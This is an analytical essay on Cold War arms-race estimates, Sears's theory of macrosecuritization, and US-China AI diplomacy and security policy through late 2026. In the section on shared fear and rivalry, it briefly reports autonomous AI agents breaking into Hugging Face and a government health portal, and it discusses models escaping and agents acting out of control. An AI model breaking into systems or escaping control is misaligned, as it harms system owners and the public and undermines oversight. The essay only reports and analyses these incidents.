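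The new estimate did help officials resist an even larger build-up. The Air Force and Navy wanted 3,569 missiles by 1967, almost twice as many as McNamara did, and their proposals would have cost about $10 billion more over five years. Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, objected in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (1961) that McNamara's reductions were "not justified". Those reductions would have been much harder to defend if analysts had still been forecasting 400 Soviet missiles. McNamara also refused to seek the ability to destroy Soviet nuclear forces in a first strike, partly because he thought the Soviets would find this intolerable and might respond with an arms race.

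The accurate estimate had a different effect in Moscow. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, announced in a speech that American nuclear forces were far superior. Khrushchev had announced four days earlier that he would test a 50-megaton bomb, so the speech didn't cause that test, the largest explosion in history, although Belfield describes it and another Soviet nuclear test as the immediate response. The speech is more plausibly linked to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. The Soviets had few ICBMs but hundreds of medium-range missiles, and putting some of them in Cuba was a quick way to threaten American cities. An accurate estimate could therefore calm the Americans, but Khrushchev could also learn from it that his bluff had failed. The Soviets then built ICBMs so quickly that they had more than the United States by about 1970.

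### Team B

During the late 1960s, American analysts repeatedly underestimated how fast the Soviets were building weapons. By the mid-1970s conservative critics were calling the CIA complacent, and in 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts reassess the secret evidence. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the best-known panel, which examined what the Soviets wanted and is usually what people mean by "Team B".

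Its members argued that the CIA had focused too much on hardware and had assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. In their view, the Soviets wanted superiority, not just deterrence, and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

Several of the panel's forecasts were much too high. It thought the Soviets might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had about 235. It also found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a way of detecting American submarines without using sound, and suggested that this lack of evidence might mean they had deployed one secretly. By that reasoning, a failure to find such a system could not have proved the panel wrong.

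They had a better case on intent. Soviet military writers did discuss how to win a nuclear war, and counting missiles couldn't show whether the Politburo agreed with them. The CIA wasn't much more accurate in these years, since its analysts also overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernize their forces.

Team B's effect on policy is hard to isolate. Its conclusions leaked to the press just before Jimmy Carter became president, but he still cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977 and signed another arms control treaty in 1979. American military spending rose faster after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, and faster again under Ronald Reagan. Reagan gave jobs to several people who had worked on Team B, including Pipes, so it probably helped a political movement that was already growing. The invasion and the real Soviet build-up would have helped that movement anyway.

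### One side gives up biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, which he said had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and ordered the military to dispose of its stocks. His officials had little reliable intelligence on the Soviet programme, so they focused on how useful the weapons were. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may spread to the people who released them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its research risked showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

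In the terms used for AI, this was mostly an assessment of a shared hazard, and it led the United States to give up all biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Politics also helped. Protesters were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army site in Utah that tested nerve gas. But those protests were about chemicals, and Nixon kept much of the chemical arsenal, so the judgement that germs had little military use seems to have mattered.

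In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. It then secretly expanded its programme into what Belfield calls the largest in history. He says this was at least partly because Soviet leaders assumed the Americans would cheat. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the United States had a hidden programme.

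The FBI may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons work. The aim was presumably to make the Soviets waste money. If Garthoff was right, the FBI was spreading a suspicion that the US government's own policy should have ended.

The Soviets might have expanded the programme anyway. They had been working on biological weapons since the 1920s, and some leading biologists who wanted money for genetics had promised the government new kinds of weapons. As Belfield notes in an exchange with a reader, many officials and soldiers also had a stake in the programme's growth. These people needed a justification, and a hidden American programme was ideal because nobody could disprove it. The convention had no inspectors, partly because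 the Soviet Union had long opposed intrusive inspections. Alibek toured American facilities in 1991 and wrote that he found no programme, but by then the Soviet one had been growing for almost twenty years.

### Counting from space

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences, and an interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side would check the other with "national technical means of verification", a deliberately vague phrase that covered spy satellites, radar and listening posts. Both promised not to interfere with these methods and not to hide weapons from them.

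This worked because an ICBM silo is big, stays in one place and takes many months to build. Each side could count the other's silos and knew its own could be counted, so a government that cheated would probably be caught before it gained much. Neither side had to trust the other's figures or let in inspectors. The photographs didn't have to be public, and the American government didn't officially admit it had photographic spy satellites until 1978.

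But the United States had been photographing Soviet missile sites for more than a decade by then, and for much of that time it had simply watched the Soviet force grow. Satellites made it possible to keep an agreement but didn't motivate one. The two sides reached an agreement once they were roughly level and both worried about the cost of a race to build missile defences.

They also influenced which weapons the bargain covered. The interim agreement limited launchers, which both sides could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites couldn't see. The competition then shifted to warheads. During the 1970s both sides fitted several warheads to many of their missiles, and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled. Verification wasn't the only obstacle to a limit on warheads, because the United States was ahead in this technology and reluctant to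 give it up.

### What the calming estimates had in common

| What officials or scientists believed | How they could check it | Who made it public | Could it support an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany may be building a bomb | By capturing papers and scientists | Almost nobody during the war | No, the countries were soon at war |
| The Soviets will soon have hundreds of ICBMs | By satellite, from 1960 | Leakers and politicians | No, since it was a forecast |
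| The Soviets want to win a nuclear war | Not by any photograph | Leakers | No, it was a reason to distrust agreements |
| The Americans have hidden biological weapons | By visiting laboratories | Nobody, as the Soviet programme was secret | Only with inspections |
| Biological weapons add little to American security | By testing the weapons | The president | Yes, but nobody could verify it |
| The Soviets have a certain number of launchers | By satellite | The government, in part | Yes, because both sides could count |

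Checking estimates helped most when both sides could do it. In 1961 American satellites showed that American fears were exaggerated, but the Soviets learned only that their bluff had failed. By 1972 both countries had satellites, and each could limit its missiles knowing the other would see that it had.

Who released an estimate had a less consistent effect. Leaks fed both the fear of a missile gap and the alarm about Team B, but a leak also helped end the missile gap fear. Joseph Alsop, a columnist who had done much to spread that fear, revealed the new low figure four days after the agencies finished their September 1961 estimate. Gilpatric's speech was official and accurate, but it may still have made the Soviets more anxious.

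Timing seems to matter more than publicity. Accurate information about Germany would have been most useful in 1942, before the Manhattan Project had built its factories and taken on other purposes. Belfield admits that learning the truth, in 1944 and 1961, stopped neither build-up, and says that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one. This weakens the claim that false beliefs kept these programmes going, but it supports his main advice to make sure a rival is really racing before joining in. He also advises experts to be suspicious of demands for secrecy and to remember that governments need their help to build such weapons.

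Readers of Belfield's essay objected that he chose two cases that fit his argument, and that the scientists' fears could easily have been correct. He replied that he was telling cautionary tales, not claiming that most races rest on mistakes. He also thinks the scientists were arguably right to start the bomb project, given what they knew.

Underestimating a rival can also feed an arms race. American officials expected the Soviets to need much longer than they did to build an atomic bomb. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, shocked them, and five months later President Harry Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. An agency that had learned only to distrust alarming estimates could cause a similar surprise.

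### How much of this applies to AI

Some parts of AI are easy to count. Large data centres are visible from space and use a lot of electricity, and few companies can make the most advanced chips. Hatz finds that several proposals for governing AI treat these chips much as nuclear agreements treat fissile material. Belfield suggests other signs of a secret sprint, such as government spending and leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Signs like these might reveal fairly early that a supposed "missile gap" in AI was false, because a huge project would be hard to hide, just as Inlow thought half a million construction workers would be.

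A model's capabilities are harder to see from outside, like the number of warheads inside a missile. An agreement that limited chips might therefore push the competition towards better algorithms, which let developers do more with the same hardware. AI capabilities are also easy to exaggerate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites Missy Cummings, an expert on AI, who warns that a country could fake an advance and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that doesn't exist. Faking an AI breakthrough might take only a misleading demonstration, whereas Khrushchev had to hide the absence of missiles across a whole country.

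Governments also had time to react to a missile build-up. McNamara was willing to plan for fewer missiles than the Air Force wanted partly because he expected to detect a larger Soviet build-up early enough to respond, and a new Minuteman took about 26 months from order to deployment. Building a data centre also gives some warning, but a better training method may give almost none, and a rival that steals a finished model doesn't have to build anything a satellite could photograph.

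Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is a more hopeful precedent, because he didn't need to know what the Soviets had. A government that concluded some kind of AI was too hard to control to be useful could likewise give it up without knowing what other countries had. But Nixon gave up a weapon his generals could do without, and no company was making money from it.

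## Does a national security framing rule out cooperation between rivals?

Nixon could renounce biological weapons without waiting for anyone else, but with many dangers it does little good for one country to hold back alone. *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, a doctoral dissertation by the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears, offers an explanation of why rivals so rarely hold back together. Sears finished it shortly before his death in March 2023, and some critics of treating AI as a national security matter now rely heavily on it.

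### Sears's theory

Nobody governs humanity, so nobody can declare an emergency on its behalf. Sears argued that this leaves the decision to the great powers. His abstract, which appears in the online memorial *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, describes two competing stories about dangers such as the atomic bomb. Either humanity needs protection from the bomb itself, whoever has it, or the nation needs protection from a rival that has it. If the great powers come to share the first story, they can agree on drastic action. If the second prevails, they fear each other more than the bomb, and macrosecuritization fails.

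Sears thought the outcome depends partly on whether the distribution of power is stable, presumably because a country that expects to gain or lose power soon finds it hard to hold back. It also depends on who can influence the government at home and what leaders believe about the danger. In a separate paper, he asked which countries could destroy humanity through nuclear war, climate change or AI, and named the United States, Russia and China.

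He examined ten attempts to persuade states that something threatened everyone.

| Case | Did the great powers agree? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | No | The United States and the Soviet Union built rival arsenals |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Largely | A 1968 treaty, though nine states now have the weapons |
| Biological weapons | Yes | A 1972 convention, which the Soviet Union broke |
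| Ozone hole | Yes | States phased out the chemicals responsible |
| Nuclear winter (soot from burning cities blocks sunlight) | Partly | Arsenals shrank from the late 1980s, for several reasons |
| Global warming | No | Emissions kept rising |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | No | A 2017 treaty that no nuclear-armed state has joined |
| Climate emergency | No | Many declarations, few emergency measures |
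| Biodiversity loss | No | States missed the targets they had set for 2020 |
| Artificial intelligence | No | Governments mostly treated it as a way to get ahead |

These cases provide less evidence than their number suggests. Four of them concern nuclear weapons, and global warming and the climate emergency are largely the same problem. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to a colleague, Belfield (2023) also doubts that the biological weapons treaty should count as a success, because the Soviets cheated so extensively.

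Sears's study of AI starts in 2014 and ends before the joint statements by the United States and China. Those statements are a fair test of his theory because he couldn't have adjusted it to fit them.

### A plan to own every uranium mine

In January 1946, the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly set up a commission on atomic energy whose aims included eliminating atomic weapons. In Washington, a group of advisers including Robert Oppenheimer, the former head of the Los Alamos laboratory, worked out how international control of atomic energy might operate.

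The advisers proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving only safe work to national governments. They had decided that a ban with inspectors wouldn't be enough, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and inspectors would have to guess what its owners meant to do. Under the proposal, a national enrichment plant would break the rules whatever its purpose.

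President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch told the commission in June that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead". He had added terms under which violators would face swift punishment and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the control system was working.

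Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. On July 1, while the talks continued, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Since the Soviets could veto the plan in the Security Council, it had no real chance of being adopted.

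Each proposal would have left the proposing country safer during the transition. Baruch's would have required the Soviets to open their country to foreigners and stop their own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs without any way to know whether the Soviets were secretly making some. This fits Sears's theory well, because both governments spoke for humanity but would not risk their own security.

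A more generous American offer might still have failed. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and he was unlikely to let foreigners run Soviet mines on any terms. If he was determined to have the bomb, he had put national security ahead of cooperation before the talks began, and the Americans could not have changed that by framing the problem differently.

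### Why the ozone treaty worked

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, would drift upwards and destroy the ozone. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third.

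In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined while still aiming thousands of nuclear warheads at each other. The treaty's terms made joining easy. The Soviets could finish CFC factories that were already in their five-year plan, and poorer countries got ten extra years and later a fund to help pay for substitutes. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so countries had little to gain by staying out. As the evidence of ozone loss grew worse, members agreed to phase out CFCs completely. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover in about forty years.

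Securitization is hard to find in the ozone case, although Sears's supporters can point to a shared danger, an active group of experts and two hostile superpowers on the same side. *Ecological Security* treats ozone depletion as one of the clearest threats to people instead of states, which is much less than a threat to humanity's survival. President Reagan's economic advisers compared the price of CFC substitutes with the cost of skin cancer. The treaty's members reviewed the science regularly and tightened the limits as they learned more. In Corry's terms, this is riskification, along with a good deal of ordinary bargaining.

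CFCs also had no military use, and DuPont, the largest manufacturer, supported international limits in 1986, when it was well placed to sell the replacements. Similarly, Nixon's generals could do without biological weapons. A simpler explanation of Sears's successes is therefore that rivals cooperate when they have little to lose from restraint, whatever they think they are protecting.

A good test would be a case in which rivals gave up something valuable. Belfield suggests the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which isn't on Sears's list. The superpowers regarded each other as their main enemy, yet both accepted limits on a system meant to save their own cities. The sacrifice was smaller than it sounds, because they doubted that such defences would work and worried about the expense. Even so, both sides reached the treaty by thinking hard about their own national security.

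### Is the theory circular?

Sears defines macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone with standing presents a danger as a threat to humanity, but states don't do enough to reduce or neutralize it. Failure therefore leaves people in danger by definition, but the claim that a national security framing causes it needs evidence.

To test that, a historian needs to tell which story won without looking at the outcome. If she decides that national security won in 1946 because both countries went on to build bombs, she can't then use its victory to explain why they built them. She could instead read what officials said and wrote in the spring of 1946, predict the December vote, and check her prediction against the result. Public speeches alone might have misled her, because Baruch spoke movingly about the fate of mankind. Sears's three conditions are more useful because a historian could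 judge them in advance.

The two stories may not be fully opposed either. Lewis-Jones (2025) writes in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that national and existential security are often intertwined, since a state that neglects humanity's survival also endangers its own. A president who cares only about Americans still has a strong reason to avoid human extinction. He would disagree with Sears's ideal statesman only when a step that makes his country safer from its rival makes everyone less safe from the technology. Racing to build AI could well involve such steps, but protecting a laboratory from theft usually doesn't.

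### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks national security is the right frame for AI. His book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, argues that AGI could arrive by 2027 and lead quickly to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and that authoritarian governments could use it to conquer other countries and control their own people completely. He thought China could become competitive once its leaders took AGI seriously, especially if American laboratories remained easy to steal from.

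He argued for a lead partly on safety grounds. He expected the greatest danger during an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI systems do the work of AI researchers and progress becomes extremely fast. A country with a lead of one or two years could use perhaps six months of it to make its systems controllable, but a country only one or two months ahead would have to abandon caution for fear that its rival would overtake it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader who is further ahead takes more precautions, which supports his argument up to a point.

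He considered an international treaty but thought it wouldn't last, because any government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see how much it could gain by cheating, and a few months of secret work might be enough to win. This is a serious objection. In the economic models of firms that can stop racing, restraint also breaks down when each side learns too slowly what the other is doing.

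Aschenbrenner does not rule out cooperation altogether. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he wanted it to offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for rules on safety and proliferation. But the United States made a similar offer through the Baruch Plan in 1946, when only it had atomic bombs, and the Soviets chose to catch up instead, which took them three more years. Aschenbrenner's plan requires a lead so large that the rival gives up, and a rival that expects such a lead has strong reason to act before the United States gains it.

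Lawfare notes that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same forecasts. That is a reason to examine his assumptions closely, but it doesn't make the forecasts wrong, since he may have started the fund because he believed them.

### Futerman's reply

Gideon Futerman, who studies catastrophic risks, replied that the essay was helping to create the danger it described. By his count, Aschenbrenner mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to AI's danger to humanity. Such counts show emphasis at most, but Aschenbrenner says outright that the United States must win.

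Futerman then argues from Sears that if the national story led to failure in earlier cases, persuading Washington of it should make failure more likely with AI. He adds that AGI may be too expensive to build without a huge government effort, which a government would make only if it thought the nation's survival was at stake. By persuading officials that it is, Aschenbrenner could bring about a race that would otherwise have come later or not at all.

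The argument is weakest on cost. Companies have kept building more powerful models with private money, so AI progress doesn't seem to need a government crash programme yet.

Futerman has a stronger argument about how a country would use its lead. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, officials would have to securitize AI to get far ahead, convincing everyone that the nation's survival depended on speed. Perhaps only months later, they would have to desecuritize it by persuading the same people to slow down and use the lead for safety. The Manhattan Project carried on after its leaders knew that Germany had no bomb, and Futerman doubts that an AI project would be any easier to stop.

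The two men also disagree about what the military stakes imply. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear power might attack before its rival finished building it. Futerman thinks this gives both countries a reason to agree not to build superintelligence, even if neither fears losing control of it. He adds that such a deal would be easier than Baruch's because superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so neither side would have to give up something it already has. That advantage disappears if one side thinks it is about to build superintelligence.

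Readers objected to Futerman's claim that the national story is "definitionally" dangerous, arguing that nobody can prove a fact about the world by definition. He agreed he had worded it badly. He also said he could imagine states acting effectively even if macrosecuritization failed, so the failure Sears describes needn't be a disaster.

A more practical objection was that nobody may be able to get governments to think about AI in terms of humanity as a whole. One reader had moved towards Aschenbrenner's view because security officials seemed to be the only people who might persuade Republicans to take the danger seriously. Futerman answered that this was no reason to choose the national framing, since governments can require tests, set technical standards and impose legal duties on companies without declaring an emergency.

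Many influential people have described AI as a matter for all of humanity, at least in public. Werner notes that AI companies used to talk about progress for the good of humanity before they turned to the threat from China, and *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes Americans in policy debates who took the possibility of human extinction seriously. But *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024), which looked at nuclear weapons and climate change, found that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" such threats, apparently meaning that they come to see them as permanent, so a leader can believe that something endangers humanity and still decide that his country will have to live with it.

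### Who gets to speak for humanity?

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that framing a risk as a threat to humanity could also be dangerous if that framing prevailed. A powerful state would probably decide what threatens humanity and what others must do about it. It may then pursue its own interests while claiming to protect everyone. They point out that governments have often justified wars and interventions as ways of saving human life.

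Hobson and Corry also worry about combining the language of risk with security powers, because almost anything might contribute to a risk. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention could let a few people destroy civilization. Bostrom considered worldwide surveillance and preventive policing as possible responses. They see this as an example of where embracing security uncritically can lead.

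Two of Sears's cases partly support their warning. Gromyko could read the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve an American nuclear monopoly in humanity's name. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed five countries to keep their nuclear weapons and barred other members from acquiring them. It has probably made the world safer, and it also suits those five countries very well. A treaty between Washington and Beijing to keep advanced AI from everyone else could likewise make the world safer while serving their own interests.

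Hobson and Corry's point is about who decides. They don't say the danger is imaginary, and none of this shows that it is. Sears had come to partly agree with them. In 2020 he wrote to Belfield that the question was "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends", and that his own work had obscured differences between people.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have made several joint commitments on AI. In November 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not, and promised to cooperate. The next day, some of the countries reached a narrower agreement on government testing of models, which did not include China.

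A year later, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither was known to be planning to give up that control, and they set up no way to verify compliance.

In September 2026 Trump and Xi went a little further. After their summit in Washington, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with an exchange due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and didn't specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

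The two governments didn't fully agree on what to call the subject. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Trump said Xi seemed to like "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. A difference over what the words mean could matter more. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, and finds that they talk about AI threats in similar ways but act on them differently. Chinese officials treat these threats as challenges to social stability and national development. When Xi calls for AI to stay under human control, he may have in mind its effects on public order as well as machines that don't follow their operators' instructions.

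Trump showed no sign of abandoning the national security framing. Before the summit he wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic, but "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He has since made clear that he doesn't want to share America's technological lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Even so, he had agreed to talk to China, America's main rival, about AI accidents.

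### What came of it in November

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for a US-China dialogue on AI in a speech on November 10. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

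On November 16 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which gives the Chinese side's account, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* says that the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

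BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further and reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It doesn't say what the guardrails are, and it says Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without discussing how to define it. The United States hadn't yet published its own account when The Straits Times reported on the meeting, so the phrase is weak evidence of a commitment. A conversation between presidents also differs from the technical exchange Bessent had described, in which officials would have to show each other how they test models.

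The chip rule had precedents. Washington had also tightened its chip controls about two weeks before Bletchley and about two weeks after Lima. Both governments seem able to compete over hardware and sign safety statements in the same month. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new curbs to test this arrangement.

### Shared fear, rivalry or a trade deal?

If Sears is right, Washington and Beijing should cooperate when they fear AI more than each other. Recent events gave them some reason to. In July, during a safety exercise, a group of nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The channel followed within months, and Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent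 breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent also named uncontrollable agents as a subject for the talks, along with cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups. All of these threats can arise without wrongdoing by either government.

But rivalry also gives rivals a reason to want a way to communicate. If an American company's agent escapes and shuts down a hospital in Shanghai, Chinese officials may mistake it for an attack by the American government. Canadian officials would be much less likely to make that mistake. The more two countries distrust each other, the more they need a quick way to explain such accidents. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, when each considered the other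 its greatest threat. Bessent said in his speech that the dialogue should both protect the two countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between them.

Alternatively, AI may have been a minor part of a larger bargain. The September agreement was one item in an eight-point package with tariff cuts and a longer trade truce. Both leaders wanted a friendly summit, and a promise to talk about accidents committed them to little. If this is the main explanation, the channel is weak evidence of how either government sees AI, and it could end when the trade truce does.

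We can't tell these explanations apart by timing, because the incidents and the improvement in relations came in the same year. The content of the agreements is better evidence. None has required either country to give up a chip, a model or a month of training. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested at the Council on Foreign Relations that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. That is the unstable balance of power that Sears thought would push leaders towards the national story.

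Rivals that treat AI as a national security issue have reached some agreements since 2023, which is evidence against the claim that they can't cooperate. So far these agreements have covered accidents and misunderstandings, and each side can sign them without falling behind. They aren't yet evidence against Sears, who was asking for action large enough to reduce the danger.

Even the incident channel may be difficult to use. Triolo says both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell the other side. He thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two countries protect sensitive information. An honest report that an unreleased model has escaped would reveal roughly what that model can do. Intelligence agencies put much of their effort into learning and hiding this kind of information, so the first government to have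 such an accident will have to choose between warning its rival and keeping the secret.

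## Has security framing brought secrecy, weaker rules and national champions to AI?

Critics expect a government that treats AI as a security matter to hide what it knows, loosen the rules on its AI companies and favour a few of them as instruments of national power. The United States has done some of each since 2024. But President Trump dislikes regulation and takes advice from people who invest in AI or sell chips for it, so he might have done much of this without any talk of security.

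### What governments keep secret

The most obvious secrecy is in how the government tests models. Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the agency that protects civilian networks 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

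Plans for classified testing predate Trump's second term. In October 2024 President Biden told the NSA to develop classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks, and the Energy Department to do the same for nuclear and radiological dangers. He left unclassified testing to the US AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department.

Some of the secrecy has ordinary reasons. If the NSA published its hacking problems, developers could train their models on the answers, and the test would measure very little. Nuclear weapon designs are secret by law, regardless of AI. But these reasons justify hiding the test questions more than the results. The NSA could announce that a named model had crossed its threshold without revealing the questions.

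Civilian authorities keep secrets too. California's AI law SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires AI companies to report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. It exempts those reports from public records requests, and the office will publish only an anonymized summary each year. Legislators probably chose this because they thought companies would report more frankly in private, not because they feared a foreign enemy.

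Security framing has a clearer influence on what officials publish about rivals. In September 2025 the Commerce Department published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found them less capable than leading American models and easier to hijack. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have the Pentagon set up a cell to track China's progress towards AGI and produce classified reports at least once a year. If it were adopted, Americans could read about the flaws in Chinese models but couldn't check the estimates behind warnings that China was catching up.

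### A new name in London

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change during the Munich Security Conference. He said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties with defence scientists.

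Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and he was mostly right. The institute was already testing whether models could help people build weapons or break into computers. But it lost part of its remit on AI's effects on society, which had included biased outputs. A security institute would not treat an algorithm's unfair refusal of a loan as a threat, so the narrower remit is roughly what securitization theory predicts.

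The institute's publications don't show the same narrowing. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. That December it published a report pooling its results from more than 30 models, including findings on their ability to copy themselves and people's emotional reliance on them. The institute wasn't fully open under its old name either. When it published test results for five models in May 2024, it identified them only by colour. The new name doesn't seem to have made it more secretive, and it still studies shared hazards.

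Politics may explain the timing. Three days earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration. British ministers wanted good relations with the new administration, and dropping "safety" from a name was an easy way to please it.

In June 2025, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He thought his predecessors had used security to justify regulation, whereas critics of securitization think governments use it to escape regulation.

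### Has race talk weakened the rules?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes the fullest case that security framing has had these effects. He calls the belief that a country becomes safer by giving up oversight to get ahead in AI the "Regulation Sacrifice", and thinks it rests on three false promises. The first is a lasting lead. Abiri points out that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country would be giving up permanent protections for an advantage that might last less than a year. The second is faster innovation, though he argues that clear rules often help companies by making their liabilities predictable. The third is national security itself, which he thinks deregulation harms by helping adversaries spread propaganda, making it easier for more people to build biological weapons and eventually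 making it easier for someone to deploy a system that nobody can control.

The argument about leads is less solid than it looks, because its numbers come from a public website where users compare two answers and pick the one they like better. Users can like two models equally even when one is much better at finding flaws in software. But Abiri's point holds if the lead in dangerous capabilities is also short, and his opponents haven't shown that it is long.

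In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute make a narrower argument about risk thresholds, meaning how much danger a society will accept from a technology. Older engineering fields write these down. Aircraft designers, for example, must show that a failure likely to destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody has agreed on such a figure for a language model that helps a commander choose targets. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organizations have filled the gap with their own vague tests, and have used a supposed arms race to justify putting models into military use before they meet the standards required of other military systems.

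A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives some support to the argument that security framing weakens rules, because a defence ministry pressed a company to remove safety limits on national security grounds. According to Financial Express' *'Kicked Anthropic out of our building'* (2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use Anthropic's models for all legal purposes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let them be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and wrote that some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely. The Pentagon then barred its contractors from doing business with the company.

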